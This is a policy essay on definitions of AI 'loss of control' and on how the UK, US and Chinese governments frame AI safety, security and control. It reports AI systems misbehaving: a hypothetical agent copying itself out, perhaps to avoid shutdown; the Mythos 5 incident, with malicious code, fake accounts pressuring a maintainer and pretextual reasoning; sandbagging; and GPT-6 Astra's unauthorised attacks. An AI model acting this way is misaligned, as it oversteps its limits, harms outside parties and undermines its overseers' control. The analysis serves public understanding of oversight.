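Suppose a company's coding agent copies itself to an outside server without permission. Staff find the copy and shut it down after a day. They lose some working time, but the episode does no other damage.

| Definition | Is this loss of control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | No | Staff regained control at little cost |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Probably not | Staff had a way to regain control, though perhaps not a clear one at first |
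| Stix and colleagues | No, a deviation | The damage was far below $1.4 billion |
| *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* | Yes, on a literal reading | For a day, developers could not reliably predict or steer the agent |
| Barrett and colleagues | Yes, if staying on company servers was a safety constraint | The agent went outside its limits |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes for one goal, no for another | The company failed to keep the agent in, but succeeded in stopping it |
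| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | No, but a warning sign | The operator could still reverse the situation |

On the warning scale, a single case in real use would be level 2. If the agent had also copied itself to avoid being switched off, the case could count as level 3, because it would show two signs at once: self-preservation and taking resources without permission.

Small changes to the story produce different answers. If the copy hid for years and nobody could remove it, Bengio and colleagues' definition would probably cover it. Under the playbook, it would still be a deviation, despite lasting for years, until it did something costly enough to meet the dollar threshold. If the outside server belonged to a Chinese company that kept the weights, a China hawk would say America had lost control that day, even if the agent never ran there.

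### Escape, dependence and handing over

The coding agent is a small case of sudden escape, in which a system gets away from its operators and may work against their attempts to stop it. People can also lose control gradually, by depending on AI until they can't manage without it. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and leave most of it to another chapter, on human autonomy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues similarly distinguish losing control *of* AI, when a system gets past its safeguards, from losing control *to* AI, when people give up power bit by bit. They expect loss of control to come gradually. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes a similar fear from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who predicts that within 5 to 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

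Escape and dependence need different responses. Gruetzemacher recommends escalating measures against a system that resists. For accidental losses of control, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls. A circuit-breaker makes sense when AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene. But Gruetzemacher also counts prolonged dependence as accidental, and switching off the AI would not restore the skills people had lost.

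People might also hand decisions to AI on purpose. The heads of AI companies quarrelled publicly about this in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios on 25 November that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees thought that humanity would do this and in many cases should. The argument, like the one for self-driving cars, is that if AI makes fewer fatal mistakes than people do, insisting on human decisions leads to more deaths.

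An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. But Mills had collected some of Amodei's earlier remarks. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. That month he also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distributed resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people. He also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions.

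Rival executives had been criticising the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month, according to Castro.

Amodei responded the day the story appeared. He called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will "absurd", and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the same words Altman had used. Amodei had a "mixed" view of letting AI carry out whole tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought this could save many lives, but society might need to slow or stop some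 uses to protect jobs, and to limit how independently AI builds its successors.

Amodei also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his complaint that they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with him about the slogans. Amodei also had commercial reasons to speak up. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its shares had dipped below their listing-day price when he replied. Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei had not addressed his previous remarks on the topic.

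The executives' stated positions are closer than the quarrel makes them seem, and the evidence about Anthropic's staff comes from unnamed sources. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the view was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but that "people don't always think it's good". Someone who expects a handover may not want one, and may be working to prevent it.

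Amodei's answer depends on the line between governing and carrying out tasks. Driving a car is a task, while distributing an economy's resources, as in his 2024 essay, looks much more like governing. People could hand over one task after another until they depended on AI for most of what governments do, without ever deciding to let it govern. By Chin and colleagues' definition, they would still be in control as long as they could change the goals and get the results they wanted. Keeping that ability becomes harder if AI improves itself faster than people can supervise it, which is why Amodei would accept limits on such self-improvement. Anthropic has already handed over much of its programming to Claude. The company said that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September and was speeding up work on the next model.

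## What changed when "security" replaced "safety"?

In 2025 the British and American governments removed "safety" from the names of their public bodies that test advanced AI. Britain replaced it with "security", while America chose "standards" and "innovation". Some critics feared that officials would worry only about criminals, spies and terrorists, and neglect AI systems that escape human control. Research on that danger grew in Britain after the change. It is harder to know what happened in America, because the testing centre there has stopped publishing its research.

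### Accidents and adversaries

English speakers usually use "safety" for protection against accidental failures, such as an aircraft engine breaking down, and "security" for protection against attacks, such as a passenger carrying a bomb. Few languages make this distinction, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), and Chinese uses one word for both.

The two kinds of danger require different work. A safety engineer can test a bolt a thousand times and estimate how often it will break, because a bolt performs the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it. A security guard expects burglars to adapt to the defenses, but doesn't expect the contents of the vault to help them.

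A system that deceives its operators breaks both assumptions. *Our Research Agenda*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published in May 2025, includes work on "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities or bad behaviour during tests. For example, a model might misbehave only when it has evidence that the date is later than its pre-release tests. Running those tests more often wouldn't expose it, and neither would better defences against intruders, since nobody has broken in.

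In July 2026, UK AISI encountered an incident that was hard to classify while testing whether Anthropic's model Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The test ran with internet access, which was normal practice at the institute, and without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The institute concluded that no real-world harm resulted.

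UK AISI treated this as a security incident, then investigated it as an alignment failure. To the maintainer, it looked like an attack, but no human had planned it. Because the model was carrying out a plan, it wasn't much like a mechanical failure, such as a broken bolt, either.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) repeated the test in simulation to find out why the attack happened. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. If the model had confused real people with simulated ones, the attack was a mistake, which is a matter for safety. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. This makes an honest mistake less likely and its stated reasons look more like excuses. The researchers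 found similar results in models from other companies.

### What Kyle said the new name meant

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study everything from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the next government, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025.

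Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve a human culprit. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which he said other programmes in his department were addressing. It would gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

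In the letter's last substantive paragraph, Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He wrote that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but that the country must not ignore them. So although he removed "safety" from the institute's name, he kept the alignment researchers' concern in its remit, while giving it much less space than crime and weapons.

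In a written statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) also raised something closer to the hawks' concern, calling on "the democratic world" to rally together "to maintain our leadership in AI". He praised American companies for taking security risks seriously and said the institute would test models from any country. People who feared China and people who feared runaway AI could both have approved of the statement.

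Kyle's account of the past is less convincing. He told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said it had focused on security from the start. But Meyer (2025) noted in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had invited grant applications on social harms, including bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, feared that nobody in government would now deal with those harms.

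Meyer also wrote that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". That was a reasonable guess that week, because Britain had just joined America in refusing to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris. Vice President JD Vance said there that he had not come "to talk about AI safety". The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for regulation, made a similar complaint about the institute's new scope. It compared worrying only about misuse to asking who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring the aeroplane's condition.

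### What the British institute did next

UK AISI kept working on loss of control after the renaming. In March 2025, less than a month later, it was recruiting for Control and Alignment teams "to counter loss of control", alongside a team to counter misuse. Its research agenda in May listed six areas of risk, including autonomous systems as well as the new work on crime. In the autonomous systems area, staff would study whether models could get around their operators' controls and whether they tended to try. The team had already built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet, including one in which it had to smuggle out model weights while doing a legitimate job.

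UK AISI told other researchers that its Alignment Team worked on the problem of AI systems that pursue a harmful course of action and "are not under human control". It added that no known technical solution would be reliable beyond AGI.

Judging by UK AISI's blog, its work on loss of control didn't shrink after the renaming. The institute published about 25 posts in the year before, and from their titles and summaries, only one was clearly about loss of control. Of the 70 or so it published between the renaming and late October 2026, at least 15 were mainly about alignment, control or models acting against people's intentions, and slightly more were about cyberattacks, crime, biology or safeguards against misuse. The comparison is rough, because the number of posts doesn't measure effort and the young institute naturally spent its first year announcing partnerships and software.

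UK AISI had just over 30 researchers in its technical team in May 2024. It now reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding per financial year, though it doesn't say how much of this goes to alignment.

The largest new commitment was the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. Kyle helped launch it in July 2025, five months after the renaming, and said that research should ensure the technology was "behaving in our interests" (Tech.eu, *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI*, 2025). The fund began with £15 million (Transformer, *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). By February 2026 it had more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The money went to over 60 projects.

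The British government spent less than these sums, because companies and foundations also contributed. UK AISI says on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

The narrowing was real, but it mostly affected bias. The change is hard to see even there in the institute's blog, which has no post mainly about bias from before or after the renaming. The institute kept studying some other effects on society. It has published work on whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI persuades people and how much it raises productivity at work, and its 2025 agenda added a programme on society's resilience to AI.

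### America's changing names

The American AI Safety Institute was part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The heading of the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science".

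Lutnick gave CAISI a mix of jobs. It would be industry's main government contact for testing and research on commercial AI and would stay inside NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisers that month. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes his instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI would also look for "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI, which is a China hawk's concern.

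Misalignment isn't among the risks he named. It could arguably fall under his promise to identify "vulnerabilities and threats within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad", as CIO Dive reported. But the word "demonstrable" suggests otherwise, because in mid-2025 most evidence of models working against their operators came from laboratory experiments. That would be a poor reason to exclude misalignment after the Mythos 5 incident.

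Lutnick's explanation was also hard to follow, because he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" while giving the centre a list of national-security jobs. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, called his language "somewhat contradictory". Lutnick may have meant that the previous administration had used security as an excuse to police speech. If so, he and Kyle were both distancing their institutes from arguments over speech, but Kyle did it by using the word "security", which Lutnick treated with suspicion.

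The American centre's name might yet include "security". In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure.

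The administration instead chose the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't mean the centre will study superintelligence as researchers define it.

### Did the new names protect the work?

A more hopeful reading is that the new names saved the institutes. "Safety" had become a partisan word, partly because some people associated it with policing speech or preventing hurt feelings. The same staff could carry on under a name that ministers liked better. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, took roughly this view of the American change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

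The British record fits this reading well, since the work on alignment survived and grew, but it doesn't show that the change of name was the cause. Kyle insisted at the time that the institute's work "won't change", and models were improving so quickly that a British government might have spent more on testing them whatever the institute was called.

The American record fits it badly. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. By August, members of Congress were asking why the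 centre had stopped releasing its reports on AI systems.

Control of the centre was shifting too. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Some observers told the Associated Press that this could bring the centre influence and money. Others feared that politicians would soften its findings to please the industry. As long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell who is right, or whether anyone there still works on misalignment.

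One of the last public records of the centre's work is a joint evaluation with UK AISI in July 2026, which found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American models in hacking ability. In late 2024, the two bodies had jointly tested new American models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. A few tests can't establish a trend, but measuring how far China is behind is what one would expect given Lutnick's instructions to the centre.

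A week before Britain launched the Alignment Project, the White House called for similar funding for alignment research, according to Transformer. But it didn't make such research the testing centre's declared job.

### The charge of co-option

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, was more concerned about whom the British institute would serve than about what work it might drop. AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, pointed to the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and said in a statement on the renaming that the government was turning towards using advanced AI in defence. She warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could lead to such systems being approved before they were ready, and said that evaluators must be independent of industry.

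Two months later, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) set out the larger argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. In engineering, they write, safety means preventing a system from harming people, the environment or important assets. Society decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers must then show that a particular system, in a particular use, stays below that limit. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Under one industrial standard, the strictest grade of safety equipment may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

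Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations use traditional safety terms without the numbers that went with them. A traditional "safety case" is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific job. AI developers have used the term for much vaguer claims, such as that a model won't try to undermine its safeguards or cause a catastrophe, without defining "undermine" or "catastrophe" or saying how small the chance must be. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism".

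They expect it to do harm in two ways. First, a military buyer who sees familiar terms may assume that a product has met familiar standards. Second, once people associate "safety" with speculation about machines with bad intentions, politicians can easily dismiss it. Vance contrasted "hand-wringing about safety" with building "reliable power plants", although reliable power plants depend on safety engineering. The supposed race with China then becomes a reason to accept lower standards, which could leave American forces with weapons that fail or that an enemy can hack.

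This criticism applies to both groups. Hawks describe AI development as a race, and researchers who warn of extinction describe a danger so large and uncertain that ordinary limits seem irrelevant. On this account, the change from "safety" to "security" in 2025 mattered less than how AI developers had already changed the meaning of "safety".

The evidence that the British institute has drifted into defence is thin. It has close ties to the security services, and Adam Beaumont, its interim director, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. But Kyle wrote that the defence laboratory was helping to assess what advanced AI could do in sensitive areas of science, not whether it was fit for battle. None of the institute's blog posts is about approving AI for military use. The institute could still be doing such work, since it says it can't publish the full scope of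 its research.

Khlaaf's worry about industry is better supported. UK AISI depends on companies for early access to their models, and its alignment fund has taken money from them. Even so, in September 2026, seven months after the government announced OpenAI's contribution, the institute published simulation results that reflected badly on OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra had attempted unauthorised attacks through other people's software more often than the company's earlier models.

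Khlaaf and Myers West are right that "safe" means little without a specified use and an acceptable level of failure, and the institute's public work seldom gives either. They are less persuasive when they treat the study of a model's intentions as a distraction built on hypothetical scenarios. They wrote in April 2025, and fifteen months later a model with a narrow task tried to trick a real stranger into accepting malicious code. The institute's 2025 agenda also uses older engineering methods such as fault trees and STPA, the hazard analysis that Barrett and colleagues applied to loss of control.

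But the July incident also supports their main point. Whatever the reason for Mythos 5's behavior, it could reach a stranger's software project because the test was connected to the internet. The institute has since concluded that a test environment must prevent harm from the models inside it "regardless of whether they behave as expected". An engineer at a nuclear plant would have started from that rule and called it a safety rule.

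## What happens to the two words in Chinese, and in talks between the governments?

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a translator could use the same Chinese name for the British institute before and after it was renamed. Food safety is *shipin anquan*, and national security is *guojia anquan*. Engineers who need to separate accidents from attacks add another word, as in "functional safety" for equipment failures and "information security" for hacking. Officials writing about AI often use *anquan* alone, which leaves the translator to choose between "safety" and "security".

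*Kekong* (可控) means "controllable", and *shikong* (失控) means "loss of control" or, for a machine, "out of control". As in English, it may be unclear who is supposed to have control. Chinese officials have used *kekong* for AI systems that obey people, for technology that doesn't depend on foreigners, and for chatbot answers that follow the rules. They also use it in diplomacy. In September 2026 Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that their countries should keep their differences *kekong*, according to *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

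### Free of foreign suppliers

Chinese officials combine security and control in the slogan *anquan kekong* (安全可控), which American companies know as "secure and controllable". In 2014 China's banking regulator told banks that at least 75% of their information technology should be secure and controllable by 2019. American companies complained that the rules favoured Chinese suppliers and might force them to hand over source code, and the regulator suspended the detailed rules in 2015. The National Security Law of the same year made "secure and controllable" the goal for core network technology and critical infrastructure.

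An American server could run in a Chinese bank for years without a fault and still not be controllable in this sense, because its maker answers to another government. China hawks mean the same thing by control, but their concern is Chinese technology. David Feith warned the Senate about building American AI on "insecure foreign-adversary technology", and a Chinese official could give the same warning about building Chinese AI on American technology.

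China also has "security hawks", a term Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute uses in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments from May 2026. Chinese AI companies want Nvidia's H200 chips for work that domestic chips can't yet do. The security hawks will accept American chips only as a stopgap, and Beijing slowed earlier purchases while officials argued about dependence. Another contributor, Aidan Powers-Riggs, adds that buying the chips would tie China's AI industry to factories in Taiwan.

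Lee's account supports Feith's claim that Chinese officials treat imported chips as a stopgap. It also means that hawks in Washington and Beijing both wanted to keep H200s out of China, because each side wanted to stop the other country from gaining control.

The old slogan now appears in discussions of AI systems themselves. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a state-media commentary on the plans for American–Chinese AI talks, lists *anquan kekong* systems as a topic and says AI should be "controlled by people". It also criticises technological barriers and countries that guard against each other, so reading its *kekong* as freedom from foreign suppliers would make little sense. The word probably has a meaning closer to the alignment researchers' here.

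### What Chinese regulators test for

Before a company can legally launch a chatbot in China, it must file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and meet the regulator's standards. Alex Colville of the China Media Project examined a set of these standards that the regulator released in March 2025 in the name of AI *anquan*.

Developers must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The questions must cover every type of content the model generates, in every language the service supports. Developers also need safeguards against 31 "main safety and security risks". Some of these match international practice, but violations of "core socialist values", such as endangering national security and undermining national unity, are at the top of the list.

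One of the main bodies behind the standard helped write a set of sample questions that clarifies these categories. According to these questions, a safe model should recognise that advocating human rights can threaten state power and that Taiwan's democratisation undermines national unity, and academic research or public art can count as terrorism or extremism.

Colville's team then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu named none and replied that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes but also promoted the government's own. When asked about democratisation in Taiwan, Zhipu's model denied that there was any such process.

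The experiment was small, with three chatbots and a few questions, but the answers are what one would expect from the standard. They also show that this kind of testing has little to do with loss of control over the system. A question bank checks what a chatbot writes, so it wouldn't reveal whether an agent with access to a company's servers would copy itself to another machine. A model could also pass every political question while hiding what it would do outside the test.

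### Machines that compete for control

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese authorities published in September 2025 under the same administration's guidance, describes a danger that alignment researchers would recognise. It says that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, autonomously acquire outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power, which could lead to AI "competing with humanity for control". The framework calls for strictly preventing *shikong* that could threaten human survival, so that AI is "always under human control".

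These passages appear in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual study from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The military lawyer Li Qiang, who wrote it, found no established definition of *shikong* for AI in Chinese writing. English-speaking researchers haven't agreed on a definition either, so the lack of one in Chinese doesn't show that Chinese officials take the danger less seriously.

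Li proposes that people have lost control of an AI system if it doesn't work towards the goals they intended, or if they can't effectively oversee and intervene in its operation. Either condition is enough, so this definition is broader than the one in Bengio and colleagues' safety report. A coding agent that copied itself to an outside server for one day would count as a loss of control, even if staff easily shut it down.

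Li also suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it funds, trains or equips the group and helps to plan its operations. It has "effective control" over a particular act only if it directly ordered it. Similarly, a company might have overall control of an AI agent that it trained and set to work, but no effective control over an attack that nobody ordered. The distinction could be useful when a company and the victims of an accident dispute who was responsible.

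The framework uses its terms inconsistently. It applies *shikong* to AI that escapes human control, but also to knowledge that terrorists might get from a model about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This second case is misuse and resembles the American hawks' fear of dangerous technology reaching the wrong people. *Kekong* describes AI that stays under human control in one passage, but in another, on guardrails, it describes a model's output, which should be controllable, "compliant" and safe. A Chinese official can therefore cite the framework, in the same words, when discussing either loss of control over AI or censorship.

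Translation makes some of the commitments look firmer than they are. In Li's English version, developers "will be required" to test regularly for the risk of losing control. The Chinese sentence has no word for "required" and is only a statement that developers carry out regular tests.

### Shared concern or party control?

Americans have drawn opposite conclusions from this language. Some think Chinese officials and companies increasingly share the alignment researchers' concern. Colville cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who argues that *anquan* in Chinese policy documents has begun to include international worries about existential risk. Sheehan's colleague Scott Singer points to a December 2024 pledge in which 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, promised to test their models. Singer sees "a surprising consensus" with Western developers on safeguards.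 Jack Clark of Anthropic has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

Colville thinks this mistakes party control for shared concern. The pledge's Chinese title uses only the word *anquan*, where the English version has "safety and security". Ten of the 17 signatories helped to draft the regulator's standard, which had been in preparation since at least February 2024. They would have known that testing for *anquan* involved political questions, so the pledge probably committed them to the party's idea of safety. Colville adds that some Western safety specialists count a government's use of AI to shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk, which the Chinese rules would then help to create.

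The overlap between the pledge and the standard shows that the companies knew the political meaning of *anquan*, but they may also have meant other things by it. Colville doesn't discuss the passages in Framework 2.0 about human survival. Clark has supplied evidence for both readings, since his testimony to Congress described party doctrine in DeepSeek's models.

A party that wants to control what machines tell its citizens also has its own reasons to fear a machine that nobody controls. But a company can't legally launch a chatbot without satisfying the regulator on political content, while Framework 2.0 is guidance, and its advice on testing for loss of control includes nothing as specific as the 2,000 questions. On this evidence, the party-control reading better describes what the authorities now enforce, while the shared-concern reading describes worries they have stated, which could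 become rules.

If US and Chinese negotiators agreed to test their countries' models for *anquan*, Chinese officials could say that China already does, citing tests that ask models about Taiwan. It would be much harder to cite those tests if the agreement were to test whether models evade shutdown.

### Three Americans in China

In April 2026 three Americans went to Shanghai and Beijing to talk about "control" and "security" in the alignment researchers' sense. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe the trip in *Ahead of Beijing* as a private visit by "researchers and policy practitioners". Steven Kelly, of the Institute for Security and Technology, is a retired FBI agent who served twice on the National Security Council staff. Mark Beall testified to the House China committee in 2025. Karson Elmgren studies China at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and used to work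 at OpenAI.

They arrived on 22 April and stayed for six days, speaking at the Shanghai Forum at Fudan University and at the China and Globalization Forum in Beijing. Kelly and colleagues defined loss of control as the danger that advanced AI becomes too capable and independent for people to dependably supervise or correct. Beall used Western and Confucian ideas to argue for restraint. Elmgren explained technical ways to supervise systems too complex for people to check alone, such as layers of monitoring and using AI to oversee other AI. Kelly presented his institute's scale of warning signs.

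The visitors avoided the trouble with *anquan* by giving a definition. Their Chinese listeners could hardly have thought that the talks were about chip smuggling or political censorship. But Kelly and colleagues published their account on 13 May, just before a summit, to argue for official talks. It includes almost nothing about what the Chinese participants said. They report finding a basis for structured dialogue, but they don't name a proposal that anyone in China accepted. Their account is encouraging, but it's weak evidence that the two sides agreed on the danger.

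They also presented the trip in terms that a hawk could support. They wrote that they had made "the American case" and that common cause with China was "not a concession". They also argued that if Americans stayed away, others would write the rules without them.

### Two accounts of the Beijing summit

Trump met Xi in Beijing in mid-May. The Chinese government announced afterwards that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI, but gave no date. The US government had not issued a similar statement by the following week, when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* appeared. Trump told reporters about working together on shared AI safety standards, and his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they hadn't discussed export controls on chips.

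The summit's main slogan, a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", also meant different things to the two governments that promised it. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, writes that Washington wanted competition calm enough to produce trade deals, while Beijing also wanted respect for its "core interests", above all Taiwan. Liu calls this a "mutually useful ambiguity". Negotiators may knowingly choose a vague phrase that they understand differently, because it lets both leaders leave with an agreement, and the same could be true of AI "safety".

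Beijing's interest in the subject had grown partly because of Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model. In comments for DigiChina, Lee said Chinese officials at first suspected American hype, or an excuse to deny China access. They later worried that American companies could build powerful hacking systems and keep them from China while Chinese networks remained exposed, which is a fear of a rival's AI working as intended. Paul Triolo, another contributor, thought Mythos had also increased concern in both capitals about loss of control, so the same model could give hawks and alignment researchers different reasons to support talks.

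Former American officials also had a hawkish argument for talks. In July they said that discussing AI safety would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Chinese officials could expect to learn the same things about America.

### "Super intelligence" in Washington

The dialogue began in September as part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two sides held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism during its eighth round of talks. The Biden administration had held separate talks on AI with China in Geneva in May 2024. This time, officials who also negotiated tariffs handled the subject, led on the American side by Treasury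 Secretary Scott Bessent.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the governments would create a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about "SI incidents". The White House also said they had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

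Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same dialogue and channel, but called the technology "artificial intelligence" throughout. Li and Yan's Chinese report did too, even when summarising Trump's remarks. By November Chinese state media had found a compromise. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xinhua's report on the next meeting, Trump proposes cooperation on farm products, energy and *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), "super intelligence", while Xi still talks about "artificial intelligence".

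The difference could cause confusion, because *chaoji zhineng* is also the usual Chinese term for superintelligence in the researchers' sense. A Chinese reader who didn't know that Trump means AI in general could conclude that he wanted to cooperate on machines far more capable than people.

In the September talks, Xi called for the two countries to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human *guankong* (管控), a word that covers both management and control. Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both leaders rejected calls from some in the American technology industry to slow development over fears about controlling AI. They could agree that people should stay in control of AI as long as the agreement didn't slow either country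 down.

### Human control in Shenzhen

Bessent was more specific in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said he expected the governments to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also said that Americans should have "no illusions" about their differences with China. The exchange about testing would be the most useful part for alignment researchers, if the officials chose tests relevant to loss of control.

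Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Yang and Wang, Xi said that the countries should communicate more to guard against AI *anquan* risks and "ensure that AI is always under human control". In Chinese, the quoted words exactly match a phrase in Framework 2.0, where they follow the warning about threats to human survival. Xi may have been referring to the danger that worries alignment researchers, though officials also repeat stock phrases without thinking much about where they came from.

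The next day Bessent told the television network CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He called this a major achievement of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Yang and Wang's report doesn't mention military decisions. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

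Both accounts could be accurate, because the leaders may have discussed both runaway AI and weapons. But the accounts describe different commitments. A person could approve every missile launch while an AI system in a civilian laboratory escaped its operators. A military could also have autonomous weapons that always followed orders, which would satisfy Xi's sentence on some readings but break the rule Bessent described.

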